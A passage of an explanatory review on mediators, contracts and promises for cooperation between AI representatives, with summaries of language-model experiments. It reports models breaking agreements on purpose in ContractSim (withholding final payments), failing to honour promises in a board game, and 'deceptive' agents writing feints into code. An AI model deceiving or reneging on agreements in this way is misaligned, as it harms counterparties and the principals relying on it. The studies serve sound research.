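In Chicken, when both companies delegate, a mediator can toss a coin for the loading dock, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. The plan must also deter a company from staying out and daring, which would get it 5 if the mediator always swerved for a lone client. Always daring for a lone client would deter the outsider, as it does in program equilibria, but daring with probability 1/7 is enough. An outsider that dares then expects 6/7 × 5 - 1/7 × 9 = 3, no more than it would get by delegating. Against such an outsider, the client expects about -0.43, compared with -9 if the mediator always dared. Delegating is not weakly dominant here, because the client could have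 had 1 by staying out and swerving.

In any two-player game, if only one player uses the mediator, it can choose that player's action to hold the other to the minimax payoff. The mediator can therefore sustain every payoff profile that Kalai and colleagues obtained with commitment devices, and it can run the lotteries itself.

### Groups that leave together

A mediated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deviating alone. A *strong equilibrium* also requires that no group can change its members' actions in a way that benefits all of them. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Strong equilibria are rare, and Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced mediators partly to make them more common. A *strong mediated equilibrium* is a strong equilibrium of the game with a mediator. Delegation by both companies in the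 table above is an example, because neither company gains by deviating alone and no pair of actions gives both more than 2.

With three or more players, a mediator may not be able to stop groups from leaving. Suppose any two of three companies can win an order worth 6 by bidding together, and can split the proceeds as they like. Whatever plan the mediator adopts, the two companies that get the least receive at most 4 between them. They could leave, win the order and split the 6 so that both get more.

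In this example the *core*, the set of payoff divisions that no group could improve on by acting alone, is empty. Tennenholtz reports that every symmetric game with a non-empty core has a strong mediated equilibrium that gives the players the highest possible total payoff. A weaker guarantee holds for symmetric games with *n* players, where a mediator can make the highest total payoff stable against groups of at most *k* players whenever *n* is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*). If *n* isn't divisible by *k*!, some games have such an equilibrium and others don't. Tennenholtz points out that Israel's parliament has 120 members (5!), so a mediator could protect an agreement there against groups of up to five if members were allowed to hand over their votes.

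What a mediator can achieve also depends on what it knows about the game. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different information and find that one natural class of mediators can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups of players.

### Paying for cooperation

A contract can change what the representatives want to do. Suppose the warehouse companies agree that if one representative defects while the other cooperates, the defector's company pays the cooperator's company an amount *t*. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 - *t* and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns *t* and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is better in both cases if *t* is above 1. With a payment of 1.5, the payoffs are:

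| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use this contract to introduce their work on learning agents. Once the contract is in force, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. If it takes effect only when both companies sign, signing is weakly dominant, since a company that signs gets 2 if the other signs too and 1 otherwise. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing alone.

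A larger payment protects a company against mistakes by the other company's representative. If *t* is 2, a company whose representative cooperates gets 2 even when the other representative defects, and the defector's company gets 1. This is useful when the representatives are language models that sometimes ignore their instructions.

In Chicken, the contract could require a company whose representative alone dares to pay the other company 2.5. The company that dares would then get the dock but end up with 2.5, while the other would end up with 3.5. Each representative would therefore do better to swerve whatever the other did, and taking turns would be the only equilibrium.

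Contracts can also produce outcomes that no mediator or program can. Suppose the first company can spend 1 on a repair that is worth 10 to the second company and nothing to itself, and the second can offer only money in return. The first company has no reason to make the repair or to delegate the decision. But if the second company pays it 5 for the repair, each ends up with 5. Without the repair, the first ends up with 1 and the second with 0. The numbers come from an example in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

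### Promises that need no acceptance

Instead of signing a joint contract, each company could promise to pay the other for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether such promises lead to efficient outcomes. In their model, players simultaneously make binding promises about what they will pay each other after each combination of actions, then play the game with those payments included. Everyone has full information, and promising costs nothing. Many economists would expect efficiency under these conditions, following Ronald Coase's argument that parties who can bargain freely will settle on an efficient outcome.

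In Jackson and Wilkie's example, two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each.

| | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| **Withhold** | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, it is weakly dominant for both to contribute, and each gets 2. But the first player can do better with a different promise. Suppose it offers the second player 1.1 for every contribution, including its own, while the second player's promise remains in place. The payoffs become:

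| | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1.8, 2.2 | -0.1, 3.1 |
| **Withhold** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

By promising to pay the second player if it contributes itself, the first player credibly commits to withhold, because contributing has become too expensive. The second player then contributes for a gain of 0.1 and the first gets 2.9, for a total of 3 instead of 4.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as what the player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this game it is 3, because a player can withhold and pay the other just over 1 to contribute. They prove that in a two-player game, an outcome without randomisation can be part of an equilibrium only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff. The two solo payoffs here add up to 6, but the players have at most 4 to share.

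Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as showing that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the result depends on the payoffs. A warehouse company that defects and pays the other to cooperate gets 3 - 1 = 2, the same as from mutual cooperation, so cooperation is still just possible. If a lone defector earned 3.2 instead of 3, the two companies' solo payoffs would add up to 4.4, more than the total of 4 from mutual cooperation, and cooperation could not be part of such an equilibrium.

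The effect on Chicken is worse, because promises destabilise outcomes that were stable without them. The first company can promise to pay the second 11 if the first swerves and the second dares. This makes daring dominant for the first company, so the second swerves and the first gets 5 without paying anything. The second company could do the same, so each has a solo payoff of 5. These add up to 10, but no outcome gives the companies more than 6 in total, so by Jackson and Wilkie's theorem neither (Dare, Swerve) nor (Swerve, Dare) survives. Any equilibrium must involve randomising over promises or actions.

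A neutral third party can restore efficiency. In a two-player game, each player can cancel the other's commitment by promising to return the money. With a third player, suppose the first company promises 10 to each of the two others if it defects. To cancel this, the second company would have to promise 20 back, although it would receive only 10. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives, and any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as one of those equilibria can survive too. The third player only has to hold the promised money. But if it colludes with one of the companies, the two can together cancel the other company's commitments.

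Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study the case where only one player, the leader, can make promises. The leader commits to both its own action and its payments. For each outcome, it works out the payment needed to make the follower's part worthwhile, then picks the outcome that leaves it with the most after paying. In the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader defects and pays the follower 1 to cooperate. The leader gets 2 and the follower 1, so this outcome is also inefficient. With two players, a computer can find the best commitment quickly. With three or more, the problem is computationally hard if one leader commits and the others then respond simultaneously.

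### What acceptance changes

Jackson and Wilkie's players cannot refuse a payment. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, lets players refuse and finds that this right is not enough. In the public goods example, a free-rider must owe the other player a payment, or nothing would deter free-riding. Each player therefore has to commit to accepting money when it contributes and the other withholds. The other player can exploit this by refusing all incoming payments and offering 1.5 in exactly that case. It then withholds and gets 4 - 1.5 = 2.5. At least one player prefers this to its share of the 4 that mutual contribution produces.

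The solution is for each player to accept payments only if the other has offered exactly the agreed scheme. If a player changes their offer, the other refuses it and both play an equilibrium of the base game. Yamada proves that, with two players, this can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, provided each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises. In the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, that allows every division of the total payoff of 4 that gives each company at least 1, so the companies still have to agree on a division.

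A joint contract can also remove the incentive to make further promises. Jackson and Wilkie propose splitting the total payoff equally after every combination of actions. The warehouse contract with a payment of 1.5 divides the total this way, so neither company can gain by adding a promise of its own. Other contracts may need a clause that rules out side deals.

The timing of offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie expect little change if the players make their promises in turn, as long as each can respond to the other. However, *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that more efficient outcomes survive when two players alternate their offers than when they make them simultaneously.

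### Learning agents that sign contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues brought contracts into *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error how to increase their own rewards. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. It takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents then play the game with the changed rewards and can still take any action.

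Their main theorem is that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward.

1. The other agents can refuse and get their default rewards. The proposer can therefore keep at most the highest possible total minus those default rewards.
2. The proposer can reach this limit. Its contract fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan by more than the agent could gain, and charges the others signing fees equal to their whole benefit from the agreement.
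3. The others are now indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they refused, the proposer could lower the fees slightly, make acceptance strictly better for them and still get almost as much. There would be no best offer, since it could always lower the fees by a little less, so refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium.
4. A contract that leads to a lower total cannot give the proposer as much, so the proposer chooses an efficient one.

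In the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total payoff is 4 and the other company gets 1 by default, so the company that proposes the contract gets 3. The leader in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's setting gets 2, because its promises bind only itself. A contract can also make the other company pay, and the outcome is efficient. The other company gets 1 in both cases.

Step 3 assumes that agents accept any contract that would make them better off. When several agents vote at once and each expects another to refuse, no single vote changes the outcome, so universal refusal can also be stable. Tewolde and colleagues make this point about their own version, in which players propose and vote on contracts. The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. If several agents can propose during a game, one may use its contract to steer the game to a point where it can demand more from the next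 proposer.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Each contract had a simple form with one adjustable number.

- In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, which earns nothing. The contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents share the cost.
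- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The contract fines an agent up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four neighbours.
- In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 for every moment of delay and the cars ahead of it lose 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to let it through.

The other two games were a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent invests up to 1, and 1.2 times the total is split equally among them. With two agents, an investor gets back 0.6 for each unit invested, so a fine above 0.4 for each unit withheld makes full investment worthwhile. With eight agents, the fine must be above 0.85. The contracts allowed fines of up to 1.2.

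Learning to use contracts is harder than the theorem might suggest, because early in training a good contract may look useless to agents that haven't yet learned how to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts, then learn which contracts to propose and accept while their behaviour in the game stays fixed.

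In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest total reward at all three group sizes. Agents that trained selfishly without contracts settled on a poor equilibrium, as did agents that could only give each other reward as gifts. In the three more complex games, the two-phase method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish training worked best because the agents had so much space that they rarely got in each other's way. In the public goods game, ordinary training with contracts did better than the two-phase method.

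These results are better evidence about incentives than about consent or enforcement. In the second phase of training, only two of the other agents had a say in whether a contract took effect, even in groups of eight. The contracts also changed the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could break one or fail to pay. Companies using such contracts would have to transfer real money to each other, and a representative would respond to the contract only if it took its principal's costs into account.

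### Trust, observation and payment

The table compares mediators and contracts with program games.

| | Program game | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the principals must trust** | Whoever verifies and runs the programs | The mediator | The court or other enforcer |
| **What someone must observe** | The programs, before they act | Who has delegated | What the representatives did |
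| **Who acts in the base game** | The programs | The mediator, for its clients | The representatives |
| **Whether payoffs must be transferable** | No | No | Yes |

A mediator solves the problem of disobedient representatives by replacing them. There is also no doubt about who has declined to use it, whereas a program that relies on simulation may punish the wrong player. But the companies have to give the mediator authority to act, and their own representatives must be unable to act alongside it. The companies also need some assurance that the mediator will follow its plan. If it is a short program, both companies can read it to check.

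A mediator with interests of its own can abuse its position. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, draw lessons from blockchains, where the operators who decide the order of users' transactions act as a kind of mediator. An operator who sees a pending trade can insert their own trade just before or after it and profit at the user's expense. Sun and colleagues also warn that a mediator that vouches for AI agents' inner workings could take bribes to misreport them, since no single agent could prove the fraud. Cryptographic proofs can show that a system ran as agreed, but in 2023 they slowed a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20.

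Contracts require the least insight into the representatives, because only their conduct matters, but the company at fault has to be able to pay. They also require something that both principals value similarly, usually money. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value to its owner, which may be worth far less to anyone who receives it. Two governments disputing a holy site might find no acceptable payment, but they could still delegate to a mediator.

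Payments are harder to renegotiate than threats. If a mediator has to carry out a threat to dare against an outsider in Chicken, both companies would prefer to call it off. A payment owed after the game only moves money from one company to the other, so no alternative payment would be better for both, as Jackson and Wilkie observe. The company that owes the money may still try to avoid paying, but the other has no reason to waive the payment.

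Tewolde and colleagues prove that both mediators and contracts can support any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the base game, even when the players must first propose and vote on the terms. In the social dilemmas they study, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as it does with programs. In their experiments, language models cooperated much more often with a mediator or contract than without one.

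### Who writes the terms

The coin that a mediator tosses in Chicken doesn't have to be fair. If the first company gets the dock with probability *w*, its expected payoff is 1 + 4*w* and the second company's is 5 - 4*w*. Suppose the mediator always dares for a lone client, so that an outsider gets at most 1. Delegating is then an equilibrium for every *w* from 0 to 1. The first company wants *w* to be 1 and the second wants it to be 0, but every value is equally efficient because the expected payoffs always total 6.

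The same conflict arises over contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The companies could add a signing fee *s* that the second pays to the first, giving the first 2 + *s* and the second 2 - *s*. Both still gain from signing if *s* is between -1 and 1, but whatever one company gains by negotiating a different *s*, the other loses.

Competition between mediators doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose mediator A gives the first company the dock three times out of four, mediator B does the same for the second company, and each mediator dares if only one company uses it. Choosing a mediator is then itself a game, because each company prefers the mediator that favors it, but both mediators dare if the companies choose different ones.

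| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator A** | 4, 2 | -9, -9 |
| **Mediator B** | -9, -9 | 2, 4 |

Both companies want to choose the same mediator but disagree about which one. If each insists on its favourite, they end up with the collapse they were trying to avoid.

An outsider with money could choose for the companies. Tennenholtz describes a third party whose only power is that people believe its promises to pay. In Chicken, it could promise the first company 11 if both companies dare and the second company 3 if both swerve. Daring is then dominant for the first company and swerving for the second, so neither payment comes due. The third party can bring about any Nash equilibrium that doesn't involve randomisation this way, without paying anything. But it could have given the dock to the second company by swapping the promises, so each company has a reason to lobby it.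 The companies could also cheat it by agreeing to swerve together and share the 3.

A rule for making proposals can settle the matter, but the companies will compete over the rule. A company that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the whole gain. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for this position, for instance by flooding the network so that the mediator never receives the others' commitments. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could cap the payments, though this would reduce the total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues have every player propose terms and then vote, with a random draw to break ties. If two companies each approve only their own proposal, the draw determines which one is adopted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company would propose terms that give it almost 3 and the other slightly more than 1, so each would expect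 about 2 before the draw.

Even a fair procedure works only if both companies prefer it to the default. If each expects the other to back down in Chicken, no mediator or contract can satisfy both, because their demands would total 10 and the highest combined payoff is only 6.

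## Experiments with language models as representatives

Program games, mediators and contracts help a principal only if its representative can use them. Since 2025, several research groups have given these devices to language models. The models usually played small games with stated payoffs and were told to maximise their own score. AI companies have since released successors to nearly all the models tested, so some of the mistakes described below may already be rare.

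### Reading and writing programs

In a program game, a representative has to work out what the other side's code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this skill in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet for several rounds. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on names that hint at a program's behavior, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also prepared a masked version without comments or descriptive class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name is a random string.

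The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly predicted 88% of the masked programs and 84% of the obfuscated ones. Reasoning step by step made a much bigger difference than names did, raising a small Mistral model's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. Newer models have long since superseded all the models in this test.

An error rate of 12% would be tolerable in the warehouse Prisoner's Dilemma, where conditional cooperators remain stable as long as each reading of the other program is wrong at most a third of the time. At 12%, each company would expect 1.88 instead of 2. But SPARC is easier than the real task because it tests predictions of how a program behaves against the simplest possible opponent. A representative needs to predict how the other program will behave against its own, which may itself be reading code. The 239 programs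 also come from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader, while a company that wants to defect has an incentive to write code that looks cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs. Two agents, both running the open-weight model Kimi K2 (also superseded), submitted programs that received each other's code and played a ten-round game. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each agent could study the opponent's last program and the results before revising its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever it helped.

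The two games were the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes it. Deceptive agents were the only ones that regularly wrote feints into their code, but they did not earn much more than their opponents in either game. Cooperative agents lost a modest amount to the other two types.

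Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers earned the most and took over from every starting mix. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, meaning that each type earned at least as much among its own kind as a few newcomers could earn against it. Which type prevailed therefore depended on the starting mix.

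The tentative explanation suggested for the difference is that cooperative agents struggled to express a good defence as a program in the Coin Game, while payoff maximisers were free to combine defence with opportunism. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative agent can protect itself with tit for tat, which takes a few lines of code and is probably familiar from the model's training data. The programs for this game became simpler over the ten rounds of rewriting. In the Coin Game, a player has to predict movements on a grid and decide when taking a coin counts as an offence, and the programs became more complicated.

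These experiments are a weaker test of program equilibrium than they may seem. The simulation compared only three sets of instructions, so it doesn't rule out that another program would do better. And because each program played ten rounds, it could respond to the opponent's earlier moves instead of the opponent's code. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round of rewriting and much less afterwards. In a game played once, there are no earlier moves, so a program that doesn't read the opponent's code has nothing to respond to.

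Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also used o4-mini to write programs, but alternated between the players. The model improves one player's program while the other's stays fixed, using payoffs and error messages as feedback. The finished programs don't read each other when they run. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the model found the best outcome almost immediately. One of these games gives both players 11 if they choose the best pair of actions, but -30 if one of them chooses the second action instead. In a harder game about gathering food on a grid, the results fluctuated and got worse in the later steps.

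Taking turns rewriting programs works well when the players want the same thing. In Chicken, the result would depend on the starting programs. If one company's program initially dared, the model would rewrite the other's to swerve, and neither company would gain from a further change. If both programs dared, the company that rewrote its program first would give way.

### Strategies written in plain language

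If a language model will interpret the other side's program anyway, the companies could publish their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tried this with a game in which one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. Each strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Sharing gives each player a payoff of 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Every pair plays twice with the roles reversed, which makes each encounter a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two strategies that share with each other earn 6.87 each, while two that take earn 4.11 each.

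Glass entered nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. The strategy that always shares came second to last, and the one that always takes came last. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 pairings, and all three models agreed on all but five. A stray space or a change of wording therefore matters far less than to an exact-copy program.

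The judge also has more power than a computer that runs code. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two copies of DupocBot, but nothing in Mirror's document determines it for two copies of Mirror. The judges chose sharing, and Glass attributes this outcome to the judge rather than the strategy. Two companies that adopted this arrangement would be trusting the model to resolve such ambiguities in their favour and to read both documents impartially.

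Two of the most successful strategies in the tournament take from each other, although both are meant to support cooperation. Cooperation Coalition takes from defectors and from anyone who is generous to them, on the grounds that such generosity helps defectors survive. Chivalry treats each recipient the way that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator. The coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because they are generous to defectors, so Chivalry takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry in return. Each earns 4.11 from the encounter instead of 6.87.

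When Glass simulated populations under strong selection, about 80% of the starting mixes led to a population with the coalition and almost no unconditional cooperators. The rest led to one in which Chivalry and unconditional cooperators both survived. The average payoffs in the two populations differed by only 0.3%, far less than strategies of these two kinds lose by fighting each other. This miscoordination between conditional commitments does not come from misreading, so better reading would not prevent it. The result depends on the nine strategies Glass chose, and the models only judged those strategies. They did not write or select strategies for a principal.

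### Choosing a mediator or a contract

Tewolde and colleagues made the most direct comparison of devices in CoopEval. They used six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice because they ran it with and without reasoning. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen 3 model, all of which have since been overtaken by newer releases. The models played every possible match-up three times in four games:

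- a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the warehouse game
- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns
- the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the lower one gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other

Each model first had to design and propose a mediator or a contract. The models then saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and ties were broken at random. With a mediator, each model then decided whether to delegate to it or act for itself. With a contract, each model decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if every model signed.

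The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For comparison, Tewolde and colleagues also let models play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see.

| | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Changing partners, with their full history** | 0.23 | not calculated |
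| **Changing partners, with their own actions only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff was 1.10 without a device, 1.83 with a mediator and 1.84 with a contract. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and what the others would rationally do, so they seem to have cooperated because the devices made it worthwhile.

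Most of the proposed mediators and contracts were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Contracts made cooperation weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most models had trouble writing contracts for the trust game, where the players have different roles. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could recognise it and vote for it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

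Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Once a sensible contract was in force, the right action was easier to see.

With a contract, one principal can also lose money through payments to another. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it was sometimes too nice in groups with occasional defectors. A mediator that only chooses actions cannot expose a principal to such payments.

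The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which each model's share of the population grew or shrank according to its payoff. This is roughly what would happen if principals kept switching to more successful representatives. Without a device, selection eliminated the few cooperators. With a mediator or contract, it eliminated the models that used the device badly, and the remaining models cooperated almost perfectly. Some models had done well only by profiting from weaker ones. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second most successful model and finished as the second least successful.

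The simulation starts from a mix of models that already cooperate fairly often, so it does not show that a population of defectors would start cooperating. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium with every device. The simulation also holds each model's behaviour constant, whereas developers under the same pressure might train models to write contracts that others misread.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, which, like the choice between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth equipment, has one equilibrium that both players prefer and another that is safer. The models averaged 3.67 out of a possible 5 without a device, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with a contract. Contracts made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Qwen, which averaged about 3.5 with them. Selection brought the average to 5 even without a device. Neither player gains by defecting if it expects the other to cooperate,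 so the models only have to expect the equilibrium they both prefer. A contract may have given the weaker models another chance to make a mistake.

### Contracts made in conversation

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the players first have to discover what to agree on, whereas a good contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only one well-chosen number. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red has only red chips and Blue has only blue ones, apart from two green chips each. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

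In the main version, the players can promise to pay for each other's moves but don't have to keep those promises. Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, none of which is still current. Each model played against a copy of itself on 80 boards, usually only once per board. On average, the players failed to honour 32% of their promises when the time came to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model, though some players may have run out of chips.

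Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. One kind of contract lists the squares each player will pay for. A language model turns the conversation into a structured list, both players confirm it, and the software transfers the chips automatically. A player who can't pay when a transfer is due scores zero for the whole game. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

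Another kind of contract leaves the agreement in ordinary language. Whenever a player moves, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the move. On boards where each player needs the other's chips, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the structured list and 46% with the ordinary-language agreement.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough to finish the game without further trading. But players with the looser agreement made fewer than half as many further offers. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with the structured list. They seem to have believed the agreement covered more than it did. Companies that want their representatives to rely on an agreement would therefore benefit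 from having them restate it precisely and confirm it.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

In CoopEval and the board game, software carries out the contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that the parties have to carry out themselves. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a catering supplier negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in free-form language. They then carry out the agreement over 11 weeks, during which ingredient prices can change and food can spoil. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were recent in August 2026, though all three companies have since released newer models.

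The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of the agreements were not expected to benefit both sides. With little or no uncertainty about prices and supplies, the contracts were close to efficient. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that on average benefited both sides. The models rarely included clauses about what to do if a delivery fell short. They added such clauses when Sajja and colleagues prompted them to, but the contracts hardly improved.

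To study how well models keep agreements, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a computed partner that complies until the other side breaks the contract. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini in 16%. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

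The models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and a customer who has received everything gains nothing by paying the final bill, so this behaviour shouldn't be attributed to incompetence. A human negotiator with the same instructions and no fear of a court might do the same. The results show that writing down and accepting an agreement doesn't by itself commit such representatives to keeping it.

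The gains from breaking the contracts were small. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 366 as a customer, compared with 344 for a customer that honored them. A modest deposit that the customer forfeits if it doesn't pay would probably have removed most of the incentive to break them.

Prompts also reduced breaches, to between 3% and 13% of games, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to defect first or described incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. But the models earned less with these prompts, and as suppliers they did considerably worse than the computed supplier that complied. A company might therefore be tempted to leave such an instruction out, and a partner that can't inspect the prompt wouldn't notice.

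The models were better at protecting themselves. They usually stopped performing their side of the contract when their partner never performed its own, although Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 as a supplier before it stopped supplying a customer who never paid.

### Bargaining from unequal positions

These studies show that capable models can find and use an agreement when the best outcome is fairly obvious. They provide much less evidence about what models do when several agreements are efficient and each principal prefers a different one.

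The board game comes closest. On 40 of its boards, Red can reach the goal alone and Blue can't. If they don't trade, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets none, but together they could get 140. Suppose Red spends 10 points to cover two of Blue's moves, and Blue promises 20 points in return. Red then ends up with 80 and Blue with 60. Any division of the 140 that gives Red more than 70 and Blue more than 0 would benefit both, so they have a lot to bargain over.

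The models made poor use of this opportunity. Without contracts, no model reached a result on any of these boards that was better for both players than not dealing. Contracts listing squares raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In about half of these contracts, the two players agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares. This seemingly fair exchange returns Red to 70 at best and gives Blue the whole gain.

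The players struck different bargains when they negotiated over points, using a third kind of contract in which a player can promise the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. On 39% of the boards, only one player was to receive anything, and for the Qwen models the figure was 74% on the boards that favour Red. Red also did well when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining 7.4 points on average. The players' bargaining positions were the same under both kinds of contract, so the form of the contract seems to have influenced which division they settled on. A principal who chooses the kind of contract may therefore have an advantage before the talks begin.

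It is hard to say whether Red's representatives were being fair or overlooked their advantage. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red may have missed the better deals because it had to work out a new route and a contract at the same time. Another limitation is that both players were always copies of the same model. Copies are likely to treat the same divisions as reasonable, while different models representing two companies may not.

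CoopEval mixed different models, but its rules left them little to disagree about. A mediator had to take the same action for everyone who delegated to it, and a contract had to attach the same payment to an action no matter who took it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither format allows a proposer to ask for more than the 2 that each side gets from mutual cooperation. If the models had played Chicken under these rules, a mediator could have made both companies swerve, but it could not have given the dock to one of them or tossed a coin for it. The random tie-break removed another source of conflict. Tewolde and colleagues considered letting the models choose among all the proposed mediators or contracts at once, but rejected the idea because the models would then have had severe difficulty coordinating on one.

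ContractSim involves a real conflict over prices, and the models almost always reached a deal. However, in both roles, they sometimes turned down an offer and later accepted a worse one. A simple rule that starts with a high target and gradually lowers it towards the value of having no deal tended to produce better contracts, especially when uncertainty was high.

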